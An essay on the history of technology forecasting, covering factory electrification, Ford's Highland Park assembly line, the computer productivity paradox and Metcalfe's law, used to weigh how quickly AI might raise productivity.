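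Ristuccia and Solomou's *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth* compares electricity use per manufacturing worker in five countries between the wars. Britain, France, Germany and Japan electrified along a similar path, but their productivity growth differed. Trend productivity growth rose in Britain and Japan over the whole period. French productivity grew quickly in the 1920s and then stagnated, and Germany had no statistically significant acceleration.

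Ristuccia and Solomou also examined 108 British industries between 1930 and 1935. The correlation between growth in electricity use per worker and growth in output per worker was only 0.22, so electricity use accounted for about 5% of the variation in output growth. Five years is a short period for testing a technology whose benefits took decades to appear, and these years fell during a depression. Data on electricity use also don't show whether a factory had changed its layout. Even so, the results are evidence against the idea that electricity reliably raised productivity wherever it spread.

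### Energy and horsepower as forecasts

Energy supply would have been a poor basis for forecasting American output in the 1920s. Between 1890 and 1920, energy use rose 4.4-fold and national product only 2.7-fold. By Devine's figures, the energy used per dollar of national product, at 1972 prices, rose from 56,000 British thermal units (Btu) in 1890 to 92,000 in 1920, then fell to 78,000 in 1930 and 69,000 in 1940.

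Suppose that an observer in 1920 had somehow known exactly how much energy the country would use in 1930, which was 22.25 quadrillion Btu. The forecast would be

national product = total energy use / energy use per dollar.

At the 1920 ratio of 92.24 thousand Btu per dollar, the forecast for national product is $241 billion, or growth of 13% over the decade. Assuming instead that the ratio would keep rising as it had since 1890 gives $205 billion, a fall of 4%. National product actually grew by 33%, to $286 billion. Perfect knowledge of energy use would not have helped much, because output per unit of energy changed.

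Installed horsepower would have misled the observer in a different way. From 1889 to 1919 it grew roughly in line with manufacturers' capital, but in the 1920s it rose by 47% while capital rose by 8%. Much of the new capacity came from giving each machine a motor large enough for its heaviest work, and those motors seldom all ran at full power together. The observer might therefore have wrongly expected the economy to need more energy for each dollar of output.

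Devine argues that better-organised factories were an important reason energy use per dollar fell. Power stations were also becoming more efficient, oil and gas were replacing coal, and manufacturing was no longer growing as fast relative to the rest of the economy. To predict this fall, an energy forecaster would have had to foresee several of these changes, none of which was visible in the supply of fuel.

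### What an observer in 1900 would have forecast

The number of electrified factories would be the natural measure of electricity's customer base in manufacturing. The nearest figure in Devine's tables is electric motors' share of power, which was about 5% in 1899, after 16 years of use. An observer who judged electricity's importance by that share would have dismissed the technology.

A forecast based on growth, by contrast, would have been too high. Motor capacity rose about 30-fold, from 16,000 horsepower in 1889 to 475,000 in 1899. Another decade at that rate would have brought it to 14 million, three times the actual figure for 1909.

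Even an S-curve would have given a poor forecast to someone who knew in 1899 that motors would eventually supply nearly all the power. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, fitted to the shares for 1889 and 1899, multiplies the ratio of electric to other power by the same amount each decade. That ratio rose about 18.5-fold in the 1890s, so the curve predicts a share of 48% in 1909 and 95% in 1919. The true shares were 25% and 53%. Early adopters such as printers and clothing makers had special reasons to want clean, steady power, so how fast they adopted it was a poor guide to how fast others would.

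Even a correct forecast of electric motors' share of factory power would not have shown when productivity would surge. A factory with one motor turning its old shafts and a factory with a motor on every machine both count as electrified, and nobody collected comprehensive data on how many factories used each arrangement. One shoe factory in Maine used a motor to turn its line shafts until 1962.

Comparisons between countries have the same weakness. David and Wright report that by the end of the 1930s electric power had spread about as far in British manufacturing as in American manufacturing. Ristuccia and Solomou object that for much of the period American factories used about three times as much electricity per worker as European ones. They suggest that both findings could be true if electricity had spread widely in Britain but each worker used relatively little of it.

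The engineers who studied how motors changed the work predicted at least the direction of change better than any of these calculations did. In 1891 H. C. Spaulding pointed out that a printer could already equip an entire printing works without shafts or belts. In 1904 another engineer, G. S. Dunn, was confident that even very small machines would soon have their own motors. Dunn was right about the motors, but unit drive became the most common arrangement only after the First World War.

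## The moving assembly line, 1913 to the 1920s

While most American manufacturers were still adding motors to old factories, the Ford Motor Company built a new one with electric power throughout. Its Highland Park plant, in the Detroit area, opened on 1 January 1910. Between April 1913 and April 1914, Ford's engineers developed the moving assembly line there and cut the labour needed to assemble a chassis (the car without its body) from about twelve and a half hours to 93 minutes.

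### A year of experiments

The engineers began with the flywheel magneto, which supplied the engine's spark. Until April 1913, each worker had assembled whole magnetos alone. The engineers split the job into 29 operations and stood 29 men along a line, where each man added his piece and passed the magneto on. The journalists Horace Arnold and Fay Faurote, whom Ford let into the plant, recorded the results in a 1915 book. According to the extracts in *Ford Methods and Ford Shops* (2013), the 29 men made 132 magnetos an hour, or about 13 minutes of labour per magneto.

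Further changes brought larger gains. In 1914 the engineers raised the line by eight inches, and the time fell to seven minutes. They also tried different line speeds. Henry Ford's ghostwritten 1922 memoir, *My Life and Work*, recounts that 60 inches a minute was too fast and 18 too slow. The engineers settled on 44, and the time fell to five minutes.

Both books give the time to assemble a magneto before the line as about 20 minutes, and later histories repeat this figure. But both also say that one man assembled 35 to 40 magnetos in a nine-hour day, which is one every 13.5 to 15.4 minutes. If the daily count is right, the first line saved between 2% and 15% of the labour, and nearly all the improvement came from later adjustments.

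The engineers then moved on to engines, transmissions and the chassis. Workers had been building each chassis on one spot and bringing the parts to it. In the autumn of 1913, the engineers used a rope and windlass to drag the chassis across the floor past piles of parts. The memoir describes six assemblers walking along with it, while a company history, *The Moving Assembly Line Debuted at the Highland Park Plant*, describes 140 assemblers along the line. Both give the new assembly time as 5 hours 50 minutes. By April 1914, chains pulled the chassis along raised rails and each man made fewer movements.

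| Part | Before the line | On the line |
|---|---|---|
| Magneto | 13.5 to 20 | 13 at first, later 5 |
| Engine | 594 (October 1913) | 238 (May 1914) |
| Chassis | 748 to 840 | 350 (autumn 1913), 93 (April 1914) |

*Minutes of labour per unit, from *Ford Methods and Ford Shops* and *My Life and Work*.*

These are minutes of labour added up over all the workers. In late April 1914, three lines turned out 1,212 chassis in eight hours, or one every 24 seconds. *Ford Methods and the Ford Shops* (2021), an article from The Henry Ford, a museum in Michigan, mistakes the labour minutes for the time between one finished car and the next.

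### Where the savings came from

A foreman with a stopwatch found that the men who joined pistons to connecting rods spent four hours of a nine-hour day walking to collect materials and put down finished pieces. He divided the job into three parts and placed the men along a slide, so that nobody had to move his feet. Fourteen men could then do the work of 28 with the same tools, and the labour per piece fell from about three minutes to 1.7. Engineers also stopped grouping machines by type and arranged them in the order of the work, which cut the distance an engine casting travelled through the plant from 4,000 feet to 334.

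The moving assembly line was the last of several changes at Ford. In *What Was the Assembly Line?*, the historian David Nye lists five practices that made up the system: dividing labour finely, making parts interchangeable, giving each machine a single function, arranging machines in sequence, and bringing the work to the worker. Ford had adopted the first four by 1911, and the number of cars made per worker almost doubled that year. Raff and Summers (1986) report in *Did Henry Ford Pay Efficiency Wages?* that most of Ford's production workers were still not on an assembly line in late 1913.

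The famous time saving on the chassis also reduced wage costs by surprisingly little. Ford's minimum pay in 1913 was about $2.34 for nine hours, or 26 cents an hour. At that rate, saving nearly eleven hours of labour cut the cost of a $600 car by about $2.84. Ford saved far more by making parts it had once bought. Nye cites an estimate that materials, including bought-in parts, cost $590 per car in 1909 and $262 in 1916, while wages per car mostly stayed between $64 and $70. The line also took up less floor space and left fewer half-finished parts lying around, but it clearly was not the main reason the Model T became cheap.

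### Why Ford could change so quickly

Ford did not have to wait for anyone else to reorganise, because it owned the factory, employed its own toolmakers and made a growing share of its own parts. In 1914 its engineers were moving more than 500 machine tools to apply what they had learned the year before. They also had a good deal of freedom. One worker, Richard Kroll, recalled that Henry Ford disliked the idea of putting a whole car on a moving line, and that the managers installed it while he was away on a trip.

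From 1908 Ford planned to make only one model, which made it worthwhile to build machines that could do only one job. One drilled 45 holes in four sides of the engine block. But Ford kept changing the Model T, and in 1913 it made more than 100 changes a month to the design of the car's parts. Wilson and McKinlay (2010), in *Rethinking the assembly line*, used more detailed company data than earlier historians had, and concluded that Ford ran the line less rigidly than those historians had thought.

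The engineers could also soon tell whether to keep a new arrangement, because they knew how many men were on a job and how many pieces those men finished in a day. Owners choosing between group drive and unit drive had no such simple test.

The year from April 1913 was only the final step of a much longer process. Slaughterhouses had moved carcasses past rows of workers before the American Civil War, and gunmakers had spent most of the nineteenth century learning to make truly interchangeable metal parts. Ford's managers had worked in canning, brewing, flour milling and sewing machines, and combined methods from all of these. Electric motors had been driving factory machinery for thirty years.

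### Labour turnover and the five-dollar day

Most of the new jobs took only minutes to learn, and many workers did not stay. In 1913 about 50,000 men left Ford, which employed 13,623 on average. That is an annual turnover of 370%, compared with the 200% common in Detroit. On a typical day a tenth of the workforce was absent.

The Henry Ford's *K-12 Research Guide* attributes the turnover to workers' dislike of the assembly line, but the dates don't fit this well. According to Raff and Summers, more than 7,300 workers left in March 1913, the month before the magneto experiment. Only 785 left in October, when the chassis line was starting up. Ford had just raised wages by 15% and stopped foremen from dismissing workers at will. Departures seem to have risen sharply again in November and December, so the line may have increased turnover, but Ford had already been dividing and speeding up the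 work for years.

In January 1914 Ford cut the working day from nine hours to eight and raised minimum pay to five dollars for workers who qualified. The offer excluded women and most men under 22. Inspectors visited workers' homes and could withhold the extra money from those who drank or gambled too much or did not save. Ford expected the scheme to cost $10 million in its first year, about half of its projected profit.

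Turnover fell to 54% in 1914 and 16% in 1915, although a recession in the Detroit area may account for up to half of the 1914 fall. Profits rose from $27 million in 1913 to $32 million in 1914. Raff and Summers estimate that productivity rose by 40 to 70% after the scheme began, but they could not fully separate the effect of higher pay from that of new production methods.

Lower turnover paid for very little of the raise. Raff and Summers put the cost of training a new worker at no more than about $30, and the fall in turnover, after allowing for the recession, at 0.52% of the workforce per day. The saving was therefore

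0.0052 × $30 ≈ $0.16 per worker per day,

or about 6% of the extra $2.66 in pay. They think that higher pay also bought more effort. William Klann, a production foreman, remembered that the managers wanted twice the work for twice the wages, and that "we just simply turned up the speed of the lines". Raff (1988), in *Wage Determination Theory and the Five-Dollar Day at Ford*, later argued that Ford was sharing its profits because it feared collective action by its workers. This is plausible, since the stages of production now depended so closely on one another that a stoppage at one could hold up the rest. On either account, Ford could afford the scheme only because it was already extremely profitable.

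### How far the method spread

Ford made little effort to keep its methods secret. Arnold described them in *The Engineering Magazine* from 1914, and David and Wright cite the historian David Hounshell's view that this openness helped the methods spread quickly in the 1920s. The general public took longer to notice. Nye found that the *New York Times* first used the phrase "assembly line" in 1923, in an article about the carmaker Studebaker.

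Other carmakers were far behind Ford. In 1914 Packard made 2,984 cars with 4,525 workers, while Ford made 260,000 with 13,000. Nye treats this as a thirtyfold difference in performance, but cars per worker is a poor measure because it depends on how many parts a company buys from others. In 1908, when Ford assembled cars almost entirely from bought-in parts, its 450 employees made 10,607 cars, or 24 each, compared with 20 each in 1914.

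European manufacturers came to Detroit after 1914 to study the line, but few could build anything comparable. Nye's *Why the Assembly line emerged in 1913 in the US* (2013) attributes this to trade barriers, which divided Europe into small markets, and to customers who wanted different products for different social classes. A line was expensive to set up and needed a large market for one product.

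For the same reason, the method did not suit many American industries. Buyers of furniture, carpets and jewellery wanted variety and new styles. Makers of locomotives, lifts and electrical switchboards had to fit each order to the customer, and never sold enough identical units to justify a line. These firms relied on skilled workers and remained profitable. Nye, citing the historian Philip Scranton, writes that this specialised production grew just as fast as mass production.

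### Car buyers before and after the Model T

In 1907, the year before the Model T went on sale, Americans had 140,300 registered cars, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *State Motor Vehicle Registrations, by Years* (1997). That was about one for every 600 people. They had 8.1 million by 1920 and 23.1 million by 1929, or about one for every five people.

Over the same period the Model T became much cheaper. Its price rose from $850 at first to $950 in 1910, then fell to $600 in 1913, $397 in 1921 and under $300 by 1926. Nye calculates that the car cost a Ford worker 380 days' wages in 1910 and 80 days' wages in 1921.

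A simple demand equation shows why the number of existing buyers could not have revealed this market:

sales = A × price^(−e).

Here A reflects the size of the market, and e, the price elasticity, determines how strongly sales respond to price. In the year to 1911 Ford made about 35,000 cars and charged $780. Those two numbers are consistent with any value of e, because A can be adjusted to fit. But the forecast for 1914, when the price was $550, depends almost entirely on e.

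| Assumed e | Forecast sales at $550 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 |
| 2 | 70,000 |
| 5.6 | 248,000 |

Ford made about 248,000 cars in the year to 1914. An elasticity of 5.6 is probably too high to reflect price alone. The car had improved, and in the earlier years Ford could not build cars as fast as people ordered them, so some of the new sales went to people who would have paid the old price. This makes the customer base an even worse guide to later sales, because the factory's capacity partly determined the number of buyers in 1911.

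An observer could instead have extrapolated from car ownership, which was already growing fast before the Model T. The forecast depends heavily on the years chosen.

| Growth rate taken from | Forecast for 1920 | Forecast for 1929 |
|---|---|---|
| 1900–1907 (51% a year) | 29 million | 1.1 billion |
| 1904–1907 (37% a year) | 8.4 million | 142 million |
| 1906–1907 (32% a year) | 5.4 million | 68 million |
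| Actual registrations | 8.1 million | 23.1 million |

The second forecast for 1920 is almost exact, but an observer in 1907 had no good reason to prefer those three years. By 1929 the same growth rate would have given the country more cars than people. Growth probably stayed so fast until 1920 because cars kept getting cheaper, which nobody could have predicted from the registrations.

Demand also helped bring about the change in production. Nye argues that Ford would have had no reason to develop the line if Americans had wanted only 50,000 cars a year. But most of the people who made up this demand could not have afforded a car at the old prices, and counts of car owners before 1913 did not include them. Much of the price cut also came before the moving line, so Ford's whole system of production deserves credit for creating the market, not only the line.

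The supply of skilled labour would have been an equally misleading measure of available resources. In 1910 about two thirds of Ford's workforce were foremen or skilled mechanics. *My Life and Work* claims that Ford could not have trained enough skilled men in a hundred years to staff its later factories. Ford got around the shortage by redesigning the jobs, and by 1914 more than half its workers were recent immigrants from regions with little industry.

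### One company and a whole economy

Highland Park is evidence that a single organisation can rebuild its work within months, so organisations adopting AI may not always need decades to adapt. But Ford had unusual advantages. An insurer that uses AI to process standard claims might share some of them, since it controls the procedure and can check the results quickly. A hospital would find it harder to adapt, because patients differ and doctors, insurers and regulators all have a say in how it works.

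The case is much weaker evidence that AI could transform a whole economy as quickly. Nye reports Raff's estimate that Ford's productivity grew by 22% a year between 1909 and 1914, while productivity in the American economy grew by 1.5%. Productivity surged across American manufacturing only after 1919, and European manufacturers were still adopting the assembly line slowly after the Second World War.

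## Computers and the productivity paradox

Ford could measure the gain from a new assembly line within days. Companies first sold electronic computers in 1951, but a clear gain did not appear in US productivity figures for more than forty years. Forecasters misjudged the technology in both directions. In the 1940s and early 1950s they expected far too few computers, and by the 1980s economists could not understand why so many computers had done so little for productivity.

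### How many computers would the world need?

In March 1946 the committee that ran Britain's National Physical Laboratory approved a computer designed by the mathematician Alan Turing. John Womersley, who headed the mathematics division, told the committee that the machine would have so much capacity that nobody would need a duplicate. A month later the laboratory's director, Charles Galton Darwin, wrote to its parent department that it was "very possible that the one machine would suffice" for the whole country. Copeland and Proudfoot reproduce both documents in *Alan Turing*.

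Darwin had particular work in mind: the paths of artillery shells, the equations of a land survey, the electric field around a charged object. He expected the electronics to run about 100,000 times as fast as a person. His forecast amounts to

machines needed = existing demand for calculation / output of one machine.

At the time, offices, laboratories and ministries employed many thousands of people to calculate by hand. A machine as fast as 100,000 of them could plausibly have done all their work, so one machine was a sensible estimate if demand for calculation stayed the same. The physicist Douglas Hartree told the same committee that the machine would open up new ranges of problems. Yet in 1950 Hartree reportedly thought that Britain, which then had three computers, might need only one more, for Scotland.

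The most famous forecast of this kind, the supposed 1943 remark by IBM's head, Thomas Watson, that there was a world market for about five computers, is probably an invention. The IEEE Computer Society lists it as probably apocryphal, and Shapiro, in *Our Daily Bleg*, could trace it back only to a 1981 book. IBM explains it as a garbled version of a speech Watson's son gave to shareholders in 1953. He told them that IBM had taken the plans for one model, the 701, to about 20 firms, hoping for five orders, and had received 18.

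Howard Aiken, a computer pioneer at Harvard, made a similar remark that is usually quoted out of context. Cohen (1998), in *Howard Aiken on the number of computers needed for the nation*, found documents confirming that Aiken once said one or two computers would be enough, but he was talking about a special kind of use. According to History of Computer Communications' *The Entrance of IBM*, the prevailing opinion in 1950 was that eight or ten machines would satisfy everyone. That is weaker evidence, because it comes from a magazine article written 13 years later.

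IBM's forecast for its 650, a smaller computer announced in 1953, is easier to check. By IBM's account, executives expected to sell about 50, but the company installed nearly 2,000. The Computer History Museum's *IBM 650 System* gives the same figures and a rent of less than $4,000 a month. Businesses used the 650 for payroll, billing and stock control. The first one went to an insurance company, which had it calculating commissions for 7,000 agents within an hour.

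These customers should have been easy for IBM to find, because it had about 90% of the market for punched-card machines, which already did much of this office work. But Watson thought punched-card machines and giant computers belonged to "totally separate realms", as his son later wrote, so the company did not see its punched-card customers as the market for computers. IBM also had a sign of demand from the 701, which customers still wanted after production costs forced the company to double the planned rent.

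Early sales also depended on how cautious buyers were. Lord Bowden, who described himself as the first person anywhere to sell commercial computers, recalled trying to interest Britain's atomic energy authorities in a computer in about 1952. They offered to buy one if the manufacturer could build half a dozen and sell four abroad (Hansard, 1966). If enough buyers wait for others to buy first, sales figures will understate demand. Bowden thought computers changed the kind of work people could do as well as its speed, and compared them to the printing press.

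A forecast based on the supply of components would have been no better. ENIAC, the American computer completed in 1945, needed 18,000 valves (the glass tubes that served as electronic switches) and could store 20 numbers. The next design, Turing's, needed about 2,000 valves and would store 6,000 numbers as pulses of sound circulating in tubes of liquid. Dividing the supply of valves by the number in ENIAC would therefore have greatly underestimated how many computers could be built.

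### Solow's remark and David's answer

By the 1980s computers clearly had customers. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in a book review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." In the seldom-quoted sentence before it, he wrote that everyone felt they had lived through a technological revolution, yet productivity growth had slowed everywhere.

*The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1998) reports that American output per hour grew by 2.9% a year between 1948 and 1973 but by only 1.1% a year afterwards, while growth in total factor productivity fell from 1.9% to 0.2%. Computers spread during the slow period, so many people expected them to end it. The economist Zvi Griliches argued in 1997 that the slowdown was a real problem "but not a computer problem", and that economists should look at what was happening to science and invention.

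In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David compared the computer to the dynamo, or electric generator. He pointed out that the surge in factory productivity came four decades after the first central power station opened. David expected the computer's gains to take a similarly long time because computers, like electricity, belong to a network of technologies that depend on one another. His later work with Gavin Wright on factory motors developed the same comparison.

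Adding David's forty years to 1951 gives a forecast of a productivity revival in about 1991, only a few years early. But it is hard to say which date to start from. Counting from 1978, when Intel released the 8086 processor and personal computers were still new, gives 2018, which was in the middle of another slump.

### Other explanations for the missing productivity

Triplett reviewed seven explanations, including David's. The simplest is that computers were too small a part of the economy for even very fast growth in them to add much to output growth. In 1993 computing equipment made up about 2% of the capital stock, by one estimate, and earned about 0.9% of national income. The economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel estimated that computers added 0.09 percentage points a year to output growth in the 1970s and 0.21 between 1980 and 1992. When they assumed that computers earned unusually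 high returns, the contribution rose only to 0.3 or 0.4 points.

This explains why investment in computers had not raised output much. It explains less well the puzzle Solow probably had in mind, which concerned total factor productivity, a measure that already excludes the contribution of computers as an input.

The statistics may have missed the gains. More than 70% of private computer investment went to trade, finance, property and other services, where output is hard to measure. For example, a cash machine transaction cost a bank about half as much as one with a human teller, but customers made about twice as many, so the bank's costs hardly changed. The main benefit was convenience, which banks usually did not charge for. Triplett thought that measurement errors hid some of the computer's contribution but could not explain the productivity slowdown, which began abruptly after 1973, whereas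 such errors would have grown gradually.

Much of the spending may also have been wasted. Triplett cites a 1998 report in the *Wall Street Journal* that companies abandoned 42% of their information-technology projects before completion. Firms also scrapped computers that still worked. A personal computer with an 8086 chip carried out about 0.33 million instructions a second in 1978, compared with 150 million for one with a Pentium chip in 1994. Keeping every 8086 machine ever built would have added very little to the available computing power, but making them had used real resources.

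Triplett's last explanation is that people were impressed by the number of new products when they should have looked at the growth rate. The average American grocery store carried 2,200 products in 1948, 9,000 in 1972 and 19,000 in 1994. It added more products between 1972 and 1994 than in the earlier period, but the growth rate fell from about 6% a year to 3.5%. To keep productivity growing at a constant rate, an economy needs more new products each year than the year before, or more important ones.

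### How good was the comparison with electricity?

Triplett doubted that electricity was an instructive analogy for computers, mainly because of prices. The price of computing power had fallen more than two-thousandfold in about 45 years, or by at least 15% a year. By David's own account, electricity prices began to fall only in the fourth decade of electric power. The price of electric light fell by more than 85% between 1883 and 1920, but two thirds of that drop came from better bulbs.

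Triplett argued that electricity served new purposes before it replaced older technology, while computers did the reverse because their price fell much faster. Electricity at first powered things like factories far from water. It displaced the old sources of power only after a long lag, because the owner of a mill beside a stream had no reason to buy a motor while water power was cheaper. Computers displaced mechanical calculators and card sorters first, and new uses came later. People computerise the most valuable tasks first, so Triplett expected the later uses to be worth less. If he was right, there is less reason to expect a large delayed gain from computers.

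The argument about prices is convincing, but the one about the order of uses is less so. Many early motors did old work in the old way, as at the Taftville mill, where one motor turned the existing shafts. Triplett's own evidence includes a close parallel from computing. In 1967 the statistician James Longley showed that early computer programs for regression, a method of fitting equations to data, copied the shortcuts people had used on mechanical calculators. The programs repeated the errors those shortcuts caused, even though computers were fast enough to avoid them.

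A use of computers that came late can still be important. The price of computing power reflects what the last and least valuable use is worth to its buyer. It is a poor measure of the value of uses that become valuable only in combination, such as linking a retailer's tills to its warehouses and suppliers.

### The revival and its end

Productivity growth was already recovering when Triplett wrote. American output per hour grew by roughly 3% a year in the late 1990s and early 2000s, according to *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (Frey, 2026). Growth had risen by about one percentage point between the first and second halves of the 1990s. Oliner and Sichel, whose method had found little contribution from computers in the 1980s, calculated in 2000 that making and using information technology accounted for about two thirds of that rise.

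The boom did not last. Young (2025) reports in *Dark Matter* that total factor productivity in the private economy grew by 0.84% a year between 1987 and 2004 and by 0.32% a year between 2004 and 2021. Nine years of 3% annual growth in output per hour, instead of 1.1%, would leave output per hour about 18% higher than otherwise. That is a large gain, but it was a one-time increase in the level of output. People who assumed in 1999 that the new growth rate was permanent were wrong, as were those who had given up on computers in 1987.

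Crafts used growth accounting to compare computers with steam and electricity. He found that information and communications technology had done much more for growth than steam at a similar stage, and at least as much as electricity. In his view the real puzzle was why anyone had expected more from it before 1995. The figures for steam bear this out. Steam added 0.02 percentage points a year or less to productivity growth in its first sixty years. Computers alone were adding about 0.2 points to output growth within thirty to forty years of their first sale. Counting all information-processing equipment, which includes telephones and photocopiers, the figure for 1980 to 1992 was 0.35 points, about the same as steam's at its peak a century after Watt. (Per worker, the figures for computers would be slightly lower.)

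Whether technologies now pay off sooner depends on the measure. Computers were contributing noticeably to growth at an age when steam was contributing almost nothing. But the visible surge came about 44 years after the first commercial computers, compared with 36 years for factory motors. A forecaster who expects each lag to be shorter than the last has only three cases to extrapolate from (steam, electricity and computers), and computers don't fit the pattern.

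### Were the gains overstated?

Young found that the computer statistics overstate the benefits, whereas most people who think the statistics are wrong believe they miss some of them. If an industry really becomes more productive, its prices should fall relative to those of other industries and its customers should buy more. Young used this relationship to test the official productivity figures across American industries.

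In industries that bought more computer and electronic components, prices and sales implied slower productivity growth than the official figures showed. The gap was about 0.3 percentage points a year for every 1% of costs spent on these components. Once Young corrected for it, industries that used more of them no longer had faster productivity growth. For the whole economy, the overstatement came to about an eighth of measured output growth and half of total factor productivity growth between 2000 and 2021.

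One possible cause is the way statisticians adjust prices for quality. If a new model has a faster chip but costs the same as the old one, they record a fall in price and a rise in output. The adjustment is too large if buyers value the improvement less than the statisticians assume, or if the new model makes the old one obsolete. Triplett had concluded that computer price indexes did not fall too fast. Young cites a later study that found that, from 2011 to 2020, an index of this kind fell too fast by 6% a year for desktop computers and 8% a year for notebooks.

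Young's result mostly concerns products with electronics inside them. His estimates for computers and software used as equipment were not statistically significant, so they don't show that a bank or a law firm gained nothing from its computers. The method also assumes competitive markets, in which firms pass their savings on to customers. If firms that used more electronics also gained market power and kept the savings as profit, their prices would fall too little even with perfect productivity statistics. However, the result held when Young tried many other assumptions about supply and demand.

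### The productivity J-curve

In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain how productivity statistics could be too low in a technology's early years and too high later. Complementary changes such as training and redesigned procedures are investments that help produce goods for years, but national accounts leave most of them out.

Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit of goods a year. For two years it takes ten of them off production to redesign the work. The know-how they create is worth the goods they would otherwise have made, which is ten units a year, or 20 in total. From the third year, it yields an annual return of 15%, or three extra units of goods.

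| Year | Workers making goods | Goods made | Know-how created | Measured productivity | Productivity with know-how counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 90 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 2 | 90 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 3 | 100 | 103 | 0 | 103 | 100 |

*An invented example. Productivity in year 0 = 100.*

In the first two years statisticians count all 100 workers as an input but only the goods as output, so productivity seems to fall by 10%. In the third year they count the extra goods but not the know-how that helped make them, so productivity seems to jump by 14%. In the last column, know-how counts as an output when workers create it and as an input when the firm uses it, and productivity never changes. The firm does produce three extra units, but they are the return on its earlier investment in know-how.

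Measured productivity dips and then rises above its starting point, roughly tracing a J over time. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimated that counting the hidden investment associated with computer hardware and software would put American total factor productivity 15.9% above the official level by the end of 2017. They inferred the size of this investment from stock prices, since investors value companies with a lot of computer capital at far more than the price of the equipment. This method may overstate the investment, because investors also pay more for a company with market power, even if its know-how is ordinary.

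This seems to contradict Young, who thinks the official figures are too high. Both could be partly right, since one estimate concerns investment inside firms and the other concerns the quality of the goods they sell. But together they leave the contribution of computers very uncertain, more than half a century after companies began to buy them.

The J-curve is also risky for forecasting, because people can treat bad results as a sign of good ones to come. If the redesign in the example had failed, as many computer projects did, the figures for the first two years would have been the same, but output in year 3 would have returned to 100. An observer in year 2 could tell the two cases apart only by checking inside the firm whether the new procedures worked.

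### Will AI do less for productivity than the computer?

Frey, writing in May 2026, expects AI to fall short even of the computer's short boom. The computer and the internet made it faster to calculate and to find information, and people could usually trust the result. A spreadsheet might pass on a wrong number that someone had typed in, but it did not make up its own arithmetic. AI writes the report or the computer code itself, and its mistakes can look plausible. Someone with expert knowledge still has to check the work, which creates a bottleneck that Frey thinks earlier digital tools largely avoided. He calls the cost a "verification tax":

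time saved = time to do the task by hand − time to get a draft from AI − time to check and correct it.

Frey's evidence shows that AI's effect on productivity varies widely. In a large study of customer support, where tasks were standardised and answers easy to judge, an AI assistant raised productivity by about 14% on average, and by much more for novices. In a trial with experienced programmers working on their own software projects, AI tools made them about 19% slower, largely because of time spent prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting. Frey also describes a court filing from the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell with invented citations, which the opposing lawyers found before the firm did.

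National figures don't settle the matter, because both Frey's argument and the J-curve predict weak productivity growth. Frey cites an estimate from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that American labour productivity grew by only 0.2% over the year to the end of 2025, after allowing for how hard people and machines were working.

Frey contrasts computers and AI too sharply. The regression programs Longley tested got the arithmetic wrong, sometimes in the first or second digit, and a user who trusted them would have published false results. Computers became dependable partly because people spent decades finding errors like these. The trial with programmers used AI tools from early 2025, which were much weaker than those available when Frey wrote, so it is a poor basis for a long-range forecast.

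The best reply to Frey is that the total gain depends on how much work the technology can do, as well as on the verification tax on each task. Suppose people spend 10% of their working time looking things up, and a search engine saves 90% of that time. The total saving is 9%. Now suppose AI can draft a report that takes an hour by hand, and the worker spends five minutes on instructions and twenty on checking. That saves 35 minutes, or 58%. If such tasks make up 30% of the work, the total saving is about 17%, even though checking takes a third of the original hour. These numbers are invented, but they show that AI could need a lot of checking and still raise productivity more than the computer did.

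Firms can also reduce the work of checking. Programmers already use automatic tests, and a firm that processes thousands of similar claims can inspect a sample instead of reading every one. Frey accepts that AI can speed up work where errors do little damage and results are easy to test, so the disagreement is largely about how much of the economy's work meets those conditions and how much of the rest firms can redesign to meet them.

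Frey's case is strongest where a person is accountable for the result. For example, a federal judge in Texas requires lawyers to certify that they have checked any AI-drafted language using traditional legal research. A better model would make fewer mistakes, but the lawyers would still have to do the research until the judge changed the rule.

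## The internet: forecasts from users, traffic and electricity

In the 1990s forecasters used the number of users, the volume of traffic and the supply of electricity to predict what the internet would become. *The Emerging Digital Economy*, a 1998 US Department of Commerce study by Margherio, Henry and colleagues, collected many of these figures. It reported that the internet had fewer than 40 million users worldwide in 1996 and more than 100 million by the end of 1997, and that traffic was doubling every 100 days. It also cited experts who expected a billion users by 2005. That forecast came true almost on time, but the traffic figure was already out of date when the study appeared. Investors lost a lot of money on conclusions they drew from both.

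### Metcalfe's law

Around 1980 Robert Metcalfe, an inventor of Ethernet (a standard way to link the computers in an office), made a slide for customers who doubted that they needed a large network. The cost of a network grows in proportion to its number of users, n, but Metcalfe argued that its value grows with the square of n. If each user costs C and each connection is worth A, value overtakes cost when

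C × n = A × n², or n = C/A.

Metcalfe (2006) recalls in *Metcalfe's Law Recurses Down the Long Tail of Social Networks* that he wanted early buyers to try networks above this critical size. The writer George Gilder named the idea "Metcalfe's law" in 1993, and people soon applied it to networks with millions of users.

The square comes from counting connections. Each of n members can reach n − 1 others, so there are n(n − 1) connections, or about n² in a large network. If all connections are equally valuable, a company that loses money on a small network only has to keep growing to become profitable. According to *Metcalfe's Law Is Wrong* (2006), a summary of an article by Bob Briscoe, Andrew Odlyzko and Benjamin Tilly, this theory justified the boom's rush for growth and neglect of profit.

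The critics' main objection was that connections are not equally valuable, since most people contact a few others often and the rest never. Odlyzko and Tilly (2005), in *A refutation of Metcalfe's Law and a better estimate for the value*, proposed n log n instead of n². Odlyzko's slides for the University of Minnesota (2005) connect this formula with Zipf's law, a pattern in which the second most valuable item is worth half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on. One member's connections are then worth

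1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n − 1) ≈ log n,

and the connections of all n members are worth about n log n.

| Members | Value under n² | Value under n log n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 1 |
| 2 million | 4 | 2.1 |
| 10 million | 100 | 11.7 |
| 100 million | 10,000 | 133 |

*Value relative to a network with one million members.*

Whether a company that loses money on every user can become profitable by growing depends on which formula describes the network's value. Suppose a network with a million members is worth $10 a year to each of them and costs $50 a year per member to run. Under Metcalfe's law, value per member is proportional to the number of members, n, so the network breaks even at five million members. Under n log n, value per member is proportional to log n, which would have to become five times as large, and that would take 10^30 members.

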